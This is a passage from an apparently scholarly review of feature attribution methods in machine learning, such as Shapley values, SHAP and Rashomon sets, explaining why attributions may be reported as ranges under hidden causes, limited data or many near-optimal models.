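
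| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $X\rightarrow Y$ | $X$ influences $Y$, directly or through other variables |
| $X\leftrightarrow Y$ | Neither influences the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| $X\circ\!\!\rightarrow Y$ | $Y$ does not influence $X$, but $X$ may influence $Y$, or they may share a hidden cause |
| $X\circ\!\!-\!\!\circ Y$ | The data do not settle whether either influences the other |

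If income and savings are the only features, the PAG has a circle at both ends of the edge between them, so the bank learns nothing about their causal relationship. More variables can help. Suppose the records include overtime and sales commission, which are unrelated to each other but both correlate with income, and that neither correlates with savings among people with the same income. The correlations with income put arrowheads at income, as in a v-structure. The lack of correlation with savings at a given income then means that income influences savings and that the two share no hidden cause. If they did share one, people with the same income but different overtime would tend to differ in savings. Jaber and colleagues call such an arrow visible. It would bring the attribution to income back to a single value of +12, without any causal assumption beyond faithfulness and the absence of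 cycles.

Jaber and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a PAG and calculates the effect of setting any group of variables, when it can find a formula that holds for the whole class. Coalition values are effects of this kind. Where no such formula exists, *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) calculates bounds from the PAG instead. It also considers listing the relevant graphs, bounding the effect under each and combining the results, as in the bank's table. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) notes that considering every possible graph is difficult for larger systems. It instead trains a neural network once on artificial examples so that the network can estimate bounds for new datasets without a fresh optimisation.

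Caetano, Arone and Maciel (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs*, use such bounds to find which component caused a failure in a system such as a power grid. For each component, they ask how much the failure changed its behaviour, given the components that may influence it. If the PAG doesn't determine the answer, they calculate one pair of bounds for normal operation and another for the failure. The component's score is the difference between the two lower bounds or between the two upper bounds, whichever is larger.

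Their method allows for hidden causes and, by their account, finds the true source of a failure more often than competing methods. But the score reduces a range to a single number, which can mislead. Suppose the probability of some reading is between 0.2 and 0.6 in normal operation and between 0.3 and 0.7 during the failure. The score is 0.1, although the probability may not have changed or may have risen by as much as 0.5. A component with bounds of 0 and 1 in both states scores zero and goes to the bottom of the list, even though nothing is known about it. An engineer deciding what to inspect first may accept that risk, but she can't tell from the ranking which comparisons the evidence settles.

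### Attribution methods and hidden common causes

One query of arXiv in 2026 returned no paper that derives sharp bounds on causal Shapley values under hidden common causes, which is weak evidence that none exists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists how attribution interacts with confounding among the field's open questions.

Related methods avoid ranges by adding assumptions. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the bias in an estimated treatment effect among the measured variables responsible for it, and assumes that no unmeasured variable contributes. *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution* (Sun, Xia and Liu, 2024) allows for hidden common causes, but uses an instrumental variable to remove their influence and then reports single values.

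In their example, ability is unrecorded and influences both education and income. People with the education level in question have an average ability of 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the whole population. Ability adds directly to income, so an ordinary model attributes the extra 0.25 to education. Sun and colleagues instead train the model on education levels predicted from parents' education. They assume that parental education is unrelated to ability and affects income only through a person's own education.

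An instrument alone often gives only a range, as in the earlier example of randomly offered places on a programme. Sun and colleagues get a single value by also assuming that the hidden cause adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the values of the features. That assumption would fail if ability made each year of education more valuable. They acknowledge that their method works less well when the instrument's assumptions don't hold. Those assumptions are easy to question for parental education, since educated parents may also have useful contacts.

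### Bounds on explanations of income

Gao and Zhao calculated bounds for a related measure using records of 36,566 working adults from a 1994 United States dataset and a sample from a 2018 survey. They asked how much of the variation in the logarithm of income comes from race, sex and education. In their graph, race and sex can influence education, and all three can influence income. Their main analysis assumes comonotonicity, meaning that an intervention never changes how people rank. Under that assumption, education explains between 5.4% and 15.7% of the variation, depending on age and year, sex explains between 1.3% and 9.3%, and race explains little or nothing.

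Without comonotonicity, the results look very different. The table gives their bounds for the youngest and oldest groups.

| Factor | Ages 25 to 29 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.0092 to 0.9669 | 0.0036 to 0.8903 |
| Sex | 0.0295 to 0.9734 | 0.0955 to 0.9809 |
| Education | 0.0539 to 0.9439 | 0.1230 to 0.8811 |

These ranges have width because the share is a cross-world quantity, not because of hidden common causes, which the graph doesn't contain. Gao and Zhao's shares also overlap, so they need not add up to 1, and efficiency, which fixes the sum of Shapley values, doesn't constrain them.

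The lower end of each range deserves more trust than the upper end. The lower ends are the values under comonotonicity, and Gao and Zhao note that these are tight for any group of factors with no outside factor lying on a causal path between its members. A single factor always meets that condition, so the finding that race explains almost nothing is the smallest answer that fits the data and the graph. The upper ends come from a formula in earlier work, and Gao and Zhao warn that they are generally not tight. There may be no causal model that fits the data and the graph in which race explains 96.69% of the variation in young people's incomes. Gao and Zhao suggest that finding tight upper ends may require new computational tools that search over all the ways of matching people's outcomes under different circumstances.

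The lower ends also depend on the method used to estimate the distributions of education and income. When Gao and Zhao replaced their preferred method with one that assumes the same spread of outcomes in every group, some estimates for education fell to a fifth of their size. Another method, which assumes normal distributions, gave estimates for sex that were up to three times as large.

For young adults, the ranges for race, sex and education are almost the same, so they can't show which factor explains the most. Comparing the factors would require bounds on the differences between their shares, calculated under one causal model at a time.

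## Ranges that come from limited data or from many accurate models

Many methods report an attribution as a range for reasons unrelated to causal structure. The range may reflect limited computing time, too few training cases, uncertainty about the population, or a choice between models that predict about equally well. The two end points look the same whatever the cause, so a reader needs to know what the method varied to produce them. (Ranges can also reflect a choice between value functions, or differences between the circuits that researchers find inside a neural network.)

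### Sampling error in the explainer

Twenty features have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so software that calculates Shapley values often averages over a random sample of them.

For the refused loan applicant, fixing her income under the marginal rule adds 7 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. Software that drew 100 random orders would return an average close to 6, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. With 10,000 orders, the margin would be about 0.02. More loan records would not reduce this error, because it comes from sampling the orders.

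LIME has a similar problem, because its explanation depends on which random variations of a case it feeds the model. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues proposed versions of both methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that report this uncertainty. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as Bayesian. The approach gives credible intervals, which contain the value with a stated probability, and a formula for how many variations the software must draw to reach a chosen level of confidence.

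As Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) note in *But Are You Sure?*, this work concerns the explanations of a single trained model. A narrow interval means that the reported number is close to what the explainer would return with unlimited computing, but another model, or another sample of training data, could still give a different number.

### Too few training cases

A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. The output is the share of training cases in that leaf that belong to the class in question. If 20 of a leaf's 60 training cases belong to that class, the output is 20/60, or 0.333. A few more training cases could have changed this output, and therefore the attributions.

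To measure this sensitivity, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, add virtual cases whose class is unknown. One such case in the leaf makes the total 61. If it is negative, the output falls to 20/61, or 0.328, and if it is positive, the output rises to 21/61, or 0.344. In general, adding $m$ cases to a leaf that holds $N$ cases, $k$ of them positive, gives the range

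$$\left[\frac{k}{N+m},\ \frac{k+m}{N+m}\right].$$

The original output always lies inside this range. The range is $m/(N+m)$ wide, so small leaves are the most sensitive. With one added case, the range is 0.016 wide in a leaf of 60 cases and 0.167 wide in a leaf of 5.

Zhu and colleagues turn ranges for leaves into ranges for attributions. They keep the tree's tests and the distribution of the features fixed, so each attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, with some negative weights. To find the lowest possible attribution, their algorithm makes the virtual cases negative in leaves with positive weights and positive in leaves with negative weights. The user chooses only the total number of virtual cases, and the algorithm places them one at a time, each in the leaf where it lowers the attribution most. This finds the exact minimum because each further case in a leaf has less effect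 than the one before. For example, the first negative case in the leaf of 60 lowers its output by 0.0055, and the second by 0.0053.

Zhu and colleagues call this the pessimistic principle. They also offer an averaging principle, which places the virtual cases at random and averages the end points. The averaged range is narrower, but an unlucky placement could leave the attribution outside it.

They illustrate both with a tree that predicts diabetes from eight clinical variables and is right in 76% of test cases. The table gives the three largest attributions, with two virtual cases, for a patient whom the tree classifies as not diabetic. All three count against diabetes, and the ranges show their absolute values.

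| Feature | Attribution | Pessimistic range of its size | Averaging range of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | −0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
| Body mass index | −0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
| Age | −0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the pessimistic ranges that glucose and body mass index are the two main factors but that their order is uncertain. The first conclusion is sound, but the second may be too cautious because it relies only on the overlap between the two ranges. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their algorithm could bound the difference between two attributions directly, but they leave a detailed study of this approach to future work.

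They also compared their ranges with the bootstrap on four datasets, retraining each model on 100 resampled versions of its training data and recording how far each attribution moved. The correlation between the width of the ranges and this movement was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, which average the outputs of many trees. The ranges are a quick guide to which attributions in a forest are least stable. But a high correlation doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough, since ranges a tenth as wide would correlate just as well. Retraining can also change a tree's tests, which the method holds fixed.

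The lower ends of the ranges were only slightly better than ordinary SHAP at picking out the features that matter. In a simulation with five informative features among 50, Zhu and colleagues scored how well several measures separated those five from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.82, the lower ends of their ranges scored 0.83, and another method that uses held-out data scored 0.85.

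An earlier method, from *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov, 2021), applies the same idea to any classifier that outputs probabilities. It replaces each predicted probability $p$ with the range from $(1-\varepsilon)p$ to $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ can be set to $s/(n+s)$, where $n$ is the number of training cases and $s$ the number of virtual ones. With $n=60$, $s=1$ and $p=1/3$, this again gives 20/61 to 21/61. The range shrinks to a point as the training data grow.

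In Imprecise SHAP, unlike in ordinary SHAP, a feature's contribution is the amount by which fixing that feature brings the predicted probabilities closer to the model's full prediction. Zhu and colleagues object that it is unclear when the resulting ranges would contain a tree's ordinary Shapley values.

The method lets the full prediction take a different value in each term of Shapley's formula, so its first ranges are too wide. Utkin and colleagues then use efficiency to narrow them. Suppose the total to divide is between 0.5 and 0.6, one feature's contribution is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the other's is between 0.2 and 0.3. The first contribution can't exceed $0.6-0.2=0.4$, so the upper end of its range falls to 0.4. Efficiency could not narrow the bank's bounds in this way.

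In several examples, Utkin and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 and find that features with different single values have overlapping ranges. This setting is cautious, because in their artificial datasets of 1,000 training cases it corresponds to about 176 virtual cases, whereas a single virtual case would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.001. How wide the ranges are and how often they overlap therefore depend heavily on the user's choice of $\varepsilon$.

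### An uncertain population

An attribution compares a case with a population, so it can change when the population does, even if the model stays the same. Cifuentes and colleagues study a model with yes-or-no features and assume the features are independent. The user gives a range for how common each feature is, and the method finds the lowest and highest attributions those ranges allow.

One of their examples works like a bank that refuses anyone with two or more of three warning signs. An applicant with none of them gets the loan. Suppose half the population has the first sign and half has the second. The table shows how the applicant's attributions depend on the prevalence of the third sign.

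| Share of the population with the third sign | Attribution to lacking the first sign | Attribution to lacking the second | Attribution to lacking the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The absence of the third sign is the most important reason for her acceptance if the sign is common, and the least important if it is rare. A bank that knew only that the share was between 25% and 75% couldn't rank the three features.

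Cifuentes and colleagues prove that the lowest and highest attributions always occur at corners, where every feature is either as common or as rare as its range allows. Three features give 8 corners, but 20 give more than a million, so checking them all is slow. They also show that deciding whether an attribution can reach a given value is NP-complete, even for decision trees, so probably no method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the range. Under the same assumption of independence, computing a tree's attributions for one known population takes only polynomial time, which means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

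They tested the method on California housing data with 20,640 records and eight features. They turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and trained a decision tree to predict whether a house price was above average. To simulate limited knowledge of the population, they used five samples to estimate how common each feature was and allowed one standard deviation either way. They then explained the predictions for 20 randomly chosen records.

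When each sample contained 6.4% of the data, the order of the top three features still depended on the population for 4 of the 20 records. At 12.8%, the ranking of all eight features still depended on the population for 10 of them. For one record, with samples of 0.4%, closeness to the ocean ranked above income at 252 of the 256 corners and below it at the other 4. For the same record, the range for housing age overlapped with the ranges for three other features, but housing age ranked above them at every corner.

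More data on the population would shrink these ranges, but they also depend on the assumption that features are independent, which Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge they have no reason to expect in the housing data. If the features are dependent, the true population isn't among those the method considers, and its attributions may lie outside the range. One standard deviation is also a narrow allowance, so a feature's true share could easily fall outside it.

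### Many models that predict equally well

Two models can predict about equally well and still rely on different features. A Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a margin, chosen by the user, of the lowest achievable error. In 2019, Aaron Fisher and colleagues introduced model class reliance, the range of a feature's overall importance across a Rashomon set.

The earlier example with two normal features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation is 0.8, shows how large these differences can be. Suppose the outcome is $X_2$ plus random noise with variance 1, and we consider only linear models. The best one is $f=x_2$, with a mean squared error of 1. Another model could give $X_1$ a coefficient of $\delta$ and make up for most of the change by lowering the coefficient of $X_2$ by $0.8\delta$. This raises the error by only $0.36\delta^2$. For a case in which both features equal 1,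 the marginal attribution to $X_1$ is simply its coefficient. If we accept every model whose error is within 1% of the lowest, the attribution to $X_1$ can be anything within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{1-0.8^2}}\approx\pm0.17.$$

The range would be ±0.1 if the features were uncorrelated and about ±0.71 if their correlation were 0.99. It widens because a model can more easily replace one feature with the other when the two are more alike.

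Finding the extremes is difficult for more complex models. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that ten yes-or-no features allow more than $9\times10^{20}$ decision trees of depth 4. Researchers therefore usually examine only a sample of the accurate models, so the range they find may be too narrow.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) suggests reporting only statements on which all the accurate models agree. These statements form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked. The paper's example uses five neural networks trained on artificial data in which the first two features play identical roles. Four networks rank the second feature above the first, as does the average of all five, but the network with the second-lowest error reverses them. The partial order correctly leaves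 this pair unranked and places both features above the third, as all five networks do.

Laberge and colleagues also examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They don't have access to COMPAS, so they fit models that imitate its scores. They then compare two defendants. COMPAS gave a 6 to a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a 3 to a 54-year-old white man with three. In the best-fitting model, race has a positive attribution, which means it helps to explain the younger man's higher score. Among the models within 2% of the lowest loss, some give race a negative attribution, but all give his age the largest attribution, which is positive.

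The finding about race shows that a model can imitate the scores almost as well without counting race against the younger man, but this doesn't mean that COMPAS ignores race. The imitations use seven features, whereas COMPAS uses 137, and Laberge and colleagues warn against treating their results as facts about the tool.

Their method gives exact answers for some types of model, including linear ones. For random forests, they consider only forests with at least a certain number of trees from a pool of 1,000. The lowest attribution among these forests is the average of the lowest attributions among the individual trees. This makes the calculation fast, but these forests are only part of the Rashomon set, so an accurate forest outside that part might give an attribution outside the range they find.

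The choice of tolerance also affects the result. In a study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues accepted models whose error was up to 200 dollars above the lowest. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, these models predicted prices from 40,000 to 83,000. In all of them, the house's low quality and small first floor mattered most, but only some showed the lack of a garage lowering the predicted price. With a higher tolerance, fewer conclusions would have held in all the models.

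Models in a Rashomon set, unlike members of an identified set, may fit slightly worse than the best model, and with enough data the difference would be detectable. An analyst who keeps the worse-fitting models has judged the difference too small to matter.

### The explanation of the unknown best model

Marx and colleagues set the tolerance according to the amount of data. They want to explain the model in a given class that would have the lowest error with unlimited data. Because that model is unknown, they construct a set that contains its explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

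Their first method uses a result from learning theory. For a simple enough class of models and a sample of size $n$, every model's error on the sample is, with high probability, within some margin $\epsilon_n$ of its true error. The sample error of the best model is then at most $2\epsilon_n$ above the lowest sample error, because each of the two models compared can be off by $\epsilon_n$. The method finds the lowest and highest attribution among all models within that limit. The range narrows as $n$ grows because $\epsilon_n$ shrinks. The guarantee depends on finding the true extremes, which is hard for neural networks.

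The second method, which is Bayesian, draws models from a posterior distribution and reports the range that covers most of their explanations. The third, called conformal, needs only a prior. It draws a model from the prior, uses that model to generate artificial outcomes, trains a new model on them, and measures how far the new model's explanation is from the first model's. After many repetitions, it sets the range wide enough to cover 95% of these errors.

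Marx and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They knew the true models, so they could check how often each range contained the true explanation.

| Method | How often the range contained the true explanation | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the model 100 times | 51% | 0.25 |
| Learning theory | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
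| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The first row illustrates a problem with the common practice of refitting a model many times. Refitting shows how much the model's explanations vary, but the refitted models may all be wrong in the same direction. The models here came from ridge regression, which favours small coefficients and so tends to split credit between two nearly identical features, even if only one matters. Because refitted models can share an error like this, agreement with the bootstrap is weak evidence that a range is wide enough.

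The Bayesian range depends on a good prior. When Marx and colleagues used a prior with the wrong mean, the Bayesian range contained the true explanation only 75% of the time, while the conformal range still contained it 99% of the time. They also caution that even a correct explanation of how the data arose does not in general have causal implications.

### Three tests for a range

The table asks what would remove each kind of range. The last row covers the causal bounds from earlier sections.

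| Source of the range | Would more data remove it? | Would fixing the choice of model remove it? | Would a causal experiment remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the explainer | No, but more computing would | No | No |
| Too few training cases | Yes | Yes, if the question is about the model as trained | No |
| Uncertain population | Yes | No | No |
| Near-optimal models with a chosen tolerance | No | Yes | No |
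| Unknown best model | Yes, if only one model is best | No, because the best model is still unknown | No |
| Missing causal facts | No | No | Often, but not for cross-world quantities |

An experiment may still narrow the range from near-optimal models. If researchers set $X_1$ and $X_2$ independently, the two features would no longer be correlated, and the range of ±0.17 for $X_1$ would shrink to ±0.1.

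The same example shows how a narrow range can exclude the causal attribution. With 10,000 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the attribution to $X_1$ runs from about −0.03 to 0.03. The models within 1% of the lowest error give a range of −0.17 to 0.17. But if $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and they have no hidden common cause, the causal attribution to $X_1$ is 0.4, which is outside both ranges. A million cases would narrow the confidence interval to between −0.003 and 0.003, still centred on zero.

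Switching to the causal value function doesn't solve the problem if the analyst assumes a single graph. Suppose she assumes that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and estimates the causal attribution for $f=x_2$ from the 10,000 cases. Her 95% interval would be about 0.394 to 0.406. If $X_2$ in fact causes $X_1$, the correct value is 0.

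## Whether axioms or access to the model single out one value

The argument for reporting a range when causal facts are missing has four premises:

1. The user is asking a causal question about the world.
2. The evidence does not settle the answer.
3. A single value therefore rests on a choice that the explanation does not disclose.
4. The range serves the user better than the single value.

Equivalent graphs, hidden common causes and cross-world quantities give good reason to accept the second premise. Whether the fourth holds depends on how people use explanations. Defenders of single values have objections of principle to the first and third premises. Their objection to the first is that an attribution describes a model, which anyone with access can run on any input. Their objection to the third is that the Shapley axioms permit only one value, which leaves nothing to choose.

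### The model's inputs as causes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum make the argument from access in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They intervene on a program's input fields, not on the applicant's real features. Fixing some inputs doesn't affect the others, which keep their usual joint distribution, so the causal value function becomes the marginal one. The only causal fact the argument needs is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. Identifying the attribution therefore doesn't require causal facts about the world, such as whether income influences savings or parents' wealth influences both. This holds even if the predicted outcome causes the features, as a disease causes the symptoms that a model uses to predict it.

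Janzing and his co-authors use a small example to show why they reject the conditional rule. Two binary features always have the same value, each is 1 in half of all cases, and the model is $f=x_1$. When both features are 1, the marginal rule gives attributions of ½ to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The conditional rule gives ¼ to each, because learning that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is 1 too, even though changing $x_2$ alone would never change the output. The original SHAP paper defined its values with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and his co-authors argue that the marginal rule is itself the right definition, and they warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

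Chen, Janizek and the two inventors of SHAP later took a middle position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), arguing that the choice depends on the application. They recommended the marginal rule, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model. For using a model to learn about nature, they recommended the conditional rule, which is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among correlated features.

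For their example of the first kind, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

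This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's marginal attribution is its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average removes exactly that amount from the log odds, so the marginal ranking is bound to do well, as Chen and colleagues more or less acknowledge. They also motivate the test by saying that applicants may want to know what they would have to change to get a loan. The test changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone, as editing a form would, but when a person changes one thing about her life, other things may change with it.

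For the second kind, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions. But marginal attributions did about as well when they switched to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional attributions took six hours.

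The conditional rule also gives credit to a gene that merely correlates with one of the 40, so being true to the data in this sense doesn't answer a causal question. Chen and colleagues propose using the rule to list candidates for laboratory tests. Crediting correlated genes is acceptable there because the tests will show which genes matter.

So the objection from access succeeds for questions about the function. If an auditor wants to know whether a lender's program uses an applicant's sex, the first premise is false. The causal graph is irrelevant to that question, and calculating a range over possible graphs would be a mistake.

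### What access to the model leaves open

Even a question about the function needs a comparison. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, give the example of asking why the United States economy is growing by 2%. The answer may be quite different depending on whether the person asking expected 5% growth or is thinking of a country whose economy is shrinking. In SHAP, the comparison comes from the background data, the cases from which the software draws values for the features it has not fixed. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) calls the usual choice of background data "arbitrary" because analysts choose one dataset in advance and use it for every case.

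The refused applicant with a high income and low savings shows how much the comparison can matter. She scores 40, and the bank requires at least 50. The table uses the marginal rule and the same known model throughout.

| Compared with | Their average score | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 53 | +6 | −19 |
| Accepted applicants | 74 | +4 | −38 |
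| An applicant with both high | 80 | 0 | −40 |
| An applicant with only high savings | 50 | +20 | −30 |
| An applicant with neither | 30 | +10 | 0 |

Each row is correct. The first is an average of one-to-one comparisons with every kind of applicant, weighted by how common each kind is. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest using the freedom to choose a comparison to make explanations more useful. For example, if the comparison case is the same age as the applicant, age, which she can't change, gets no credit. They admit that choosing a comparison and keeping it in mind takes effort, and that sometimes no choice is clearly best. Because the rows answer different questions, naming the comparison group is enough, and income doesn't need a range from 0 to +20.

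The marginal rule also depends on how the model behaves for inputs that never occur. In the example with two matching features, consider the functions

$$f_M(x_1,x_2)=x_1+M(x_1-x_2).$$

The two features are equal in every real case, so all these functions give the same output for real cases, whatever the value of $M$. But when both features are 1, the marginal attributions are $\tfrac12+\tfrac M2$ and $-\tfrac M2$. With $M=0$ they are ½ and 0, with $M=-1$ they are 0 and ½, and with $M=10$ they are 5.5 and −5. Someone who sees only the model's predictions for real people could not choose between these attributions. She could if she were able to run the model on any input, but she would be learning about combinations of features that no applicant will ever have.

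A dishonest lender could exploit this. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues altered models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race, as described in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023). The altered models still relied on race for realistic inputs, but the attribution to race was zero because they behaved differently on unrealistic ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports a similar set-up with a neural network that predicts who earns more than 50,000 dollars. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of sex for unrealistic inputs while leaving more than 99% of test predictions unchanged.

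Two of the three authors of the argument from access were also authors of the 2023 paper, which modifies the marginal rule. Taufiq and colleagues still set features by intervention but average only over inputs in a realistic region $\mathcal Z$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal Z].$$

Changes in the model outside the region therefore don't affect the attributions. However, the analyst now has to decide which inputs are realistic, and a feature the model doesn't use can again receive credit. If the region contains only cases in which the two features match, the modified rule gives each feature ¼ for the model $f=x_1$, just as the conditional rule does. The method also allows for causal relations among the features, but it assumes that the analyst can compute the effects of interventions from observational data.

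Access to the model helps least with questions about what would happen if a person changed. Suppose an applicant with a low income and low savings scores 30. If a clerk types a high income into her form, she scores 40 and the bank still refuses her. If she finds a better-paid job and starts to save as a result, she scores 80 and gets the loan. The model gives both scores but doesn't determine which one she would get if her income rose. Parents' wealth may influence both income and savings, so the share of low earners who would save more on a higher income could be anything from none to all. Their average score after a rise in income could then range from 40 to 80.

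Janzing and his co-authors would not disagree, because they say explicitly that they are not discussing causal relations outside the computer. Their argument therefore limits the first premise without refuting it. Marginal attributions answer a question about the program, so a bank that presents them to applicants as advice about what to change is misusing them to answer a question about the world.

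### What the Shapley axioms determine

The argument from axioms would also apply to questions about the world. If efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity are all reasonable requirements, and only one set of numbers meets them, reporting those numbers involves no arbitrary choice. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) calls this uniqueness a coveted property, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the Shapley framework as the only attribution method with these four properties.

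Sundararajan and Najmi object that the axioms single out one division only after someone has chosen the value function. A model needs a complete list of inputs, so it has no output for "income alone", and Shapley's theorem does not determine how to define one. Different value functions give very different results, so they call the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a justification for any one method.

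The axioms also apply to the value function, not the model. In one of their examples, the model is $f=y^2$, which doesn't use the second feature, $x$. The case to explain has $x=5$ and $y=5$, values that almost no other record shares. Its output is 25, compared with an average of 2.5. Under the conditional rule, fixing either feature leaves only records with this same pair of values, so either feature alone raises the expected output to 25. The two features therefore split the difference of 22.5 equally, and $x$ gets 11.25 even though the model doesn't use it. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that makes no difference, because $x$ does change the value function. But readers will probably take "makes no difference" to refer to the model.

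Sundararajan and Najmi also say that the conditional rule violates linearity, but their example of this is less convincing. They explain $y^2$ using only the feature $y$, explain a second model, $f=x$, using only the feature $x$, and then explain the sum of the two using both. The attributions to $y$ are 22.5 and 0 for the separate models and 13.25 for their sum, so they don't add up. If both features are listed every time, the attributions are 11.25, 2 and 13.25, which do add up. The example therefore shows that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in a model that predicts whether people will die within five years. When they added body mass index to the list, it received credit although the model didn't use it, and the other features received less.

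Attributions also depend on which output is explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether the explanations agree when the same model's output is given as log odds, a probability or a decision. In the bank's case, explaining the score and explaining the decision give different attributions to income. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant's high income adds 6 points to her score. But everyone with high savings scores at least 50 and nobody else does, so the decision depends on savings alone, and income gets an attribution of zero when the decision is explained.

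Axioms that refer to the model itself can single out one attribution method. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this for a version of the Shapley value that compares the case being explained with a single baseline case. For features that can take any value, infinitely many methods satisfy the four usual axioms, so Sundararajan and Najmi add two more. One requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions unchanged. The other requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution.

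Replacing the last of these axioms with proportionality, which is equally reasonable, singles out a different method, integrated gradients. Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to its input when the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients moves all the features together from the baseline to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the attributions total 216. The Shapley method assigns 170 and 46, while integrated gradients assigns 180 and 36, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of the inputs.

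Researchers who agree on an axiom may still disagree about what it should apply to. Suppose a model adds two independent features whose averages are 1.9 and 1.5, and both features equal 2 in the input being explained. The attributions are then 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such a result as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and his co-authors reply that it makes sense for the feature further from its average to explain more of the difference from the average output.

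An important part of the uniqueness argument remains, because the axioms do leave one answer once an analyst has fixed the model's output, the comparison group, the list of features and the value function. If she discloses all four choices, the third premise no longer applies. With the causal value function, though, she also has to know what the interventions would do, which can't be derived from the axioms.

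### How to share a joint effect

An analyst who knows the result of every possible intervention for every individual may still not know how much credit each cause should get. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, studies this problem for two causes that occur one after the other, such as two advertisements in a campaign. The two causes share credit for their combined effect, which is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome with neither cause.

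Suppose a bank offers a customer a budgeting course and later a bonus for regular saving. Her credit score would rise by 0 points with neither, 2 with the course alone, 3 with the bonus alone and 10 with both. She receives both, and taking the course doesn't affect whether she gets the bonus. Together they add 5 points beyond the 2 and 3 they would add separately. There is a case for crediting those 5 points to either one, because removing either would remove all 5.

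Weitze proposes four properties that any causal division of credit should have:

- Linearity: if we add two outcomes together or change their units, the credit changes in the same way.
- No Credit for No Effect: a cause that doesn't occur, or that has no effect, receives nothing.
- No Blame for No Harm: a cause can't receive negative credit if its effects are never negative and are at least as large when the other cause is present.
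- Symmetry of Causal Changes: if a rule gives the first cause credit for bringing about the second, it must apply the same logic when the first cause prevents the second.

The properties determine some of the credit for the customer's outcome, but not all of it. By linearity, we can split her outcomes into three parts: 2 points whenever she takes the course, 3 whenever she gets the bonus, and 5 more only when she has both. The bonus has no effect on the first part, so the course gets those 2 points. Likewise, the bonus gets the 3 points in the second part. In the third part, neither cause ever lowers the outcome, so neither can get less than 0 points. Their credits sum to 5, so neither can get more than 5. The course can therefore receive anything from 2 to 7 points, and the bonus receives the rest of the 10. Weitze calls these limits attribution bounds. Shapley's rule splits the 5 points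 equally, giving 4.5 to the course and 5.5 to the bonus.

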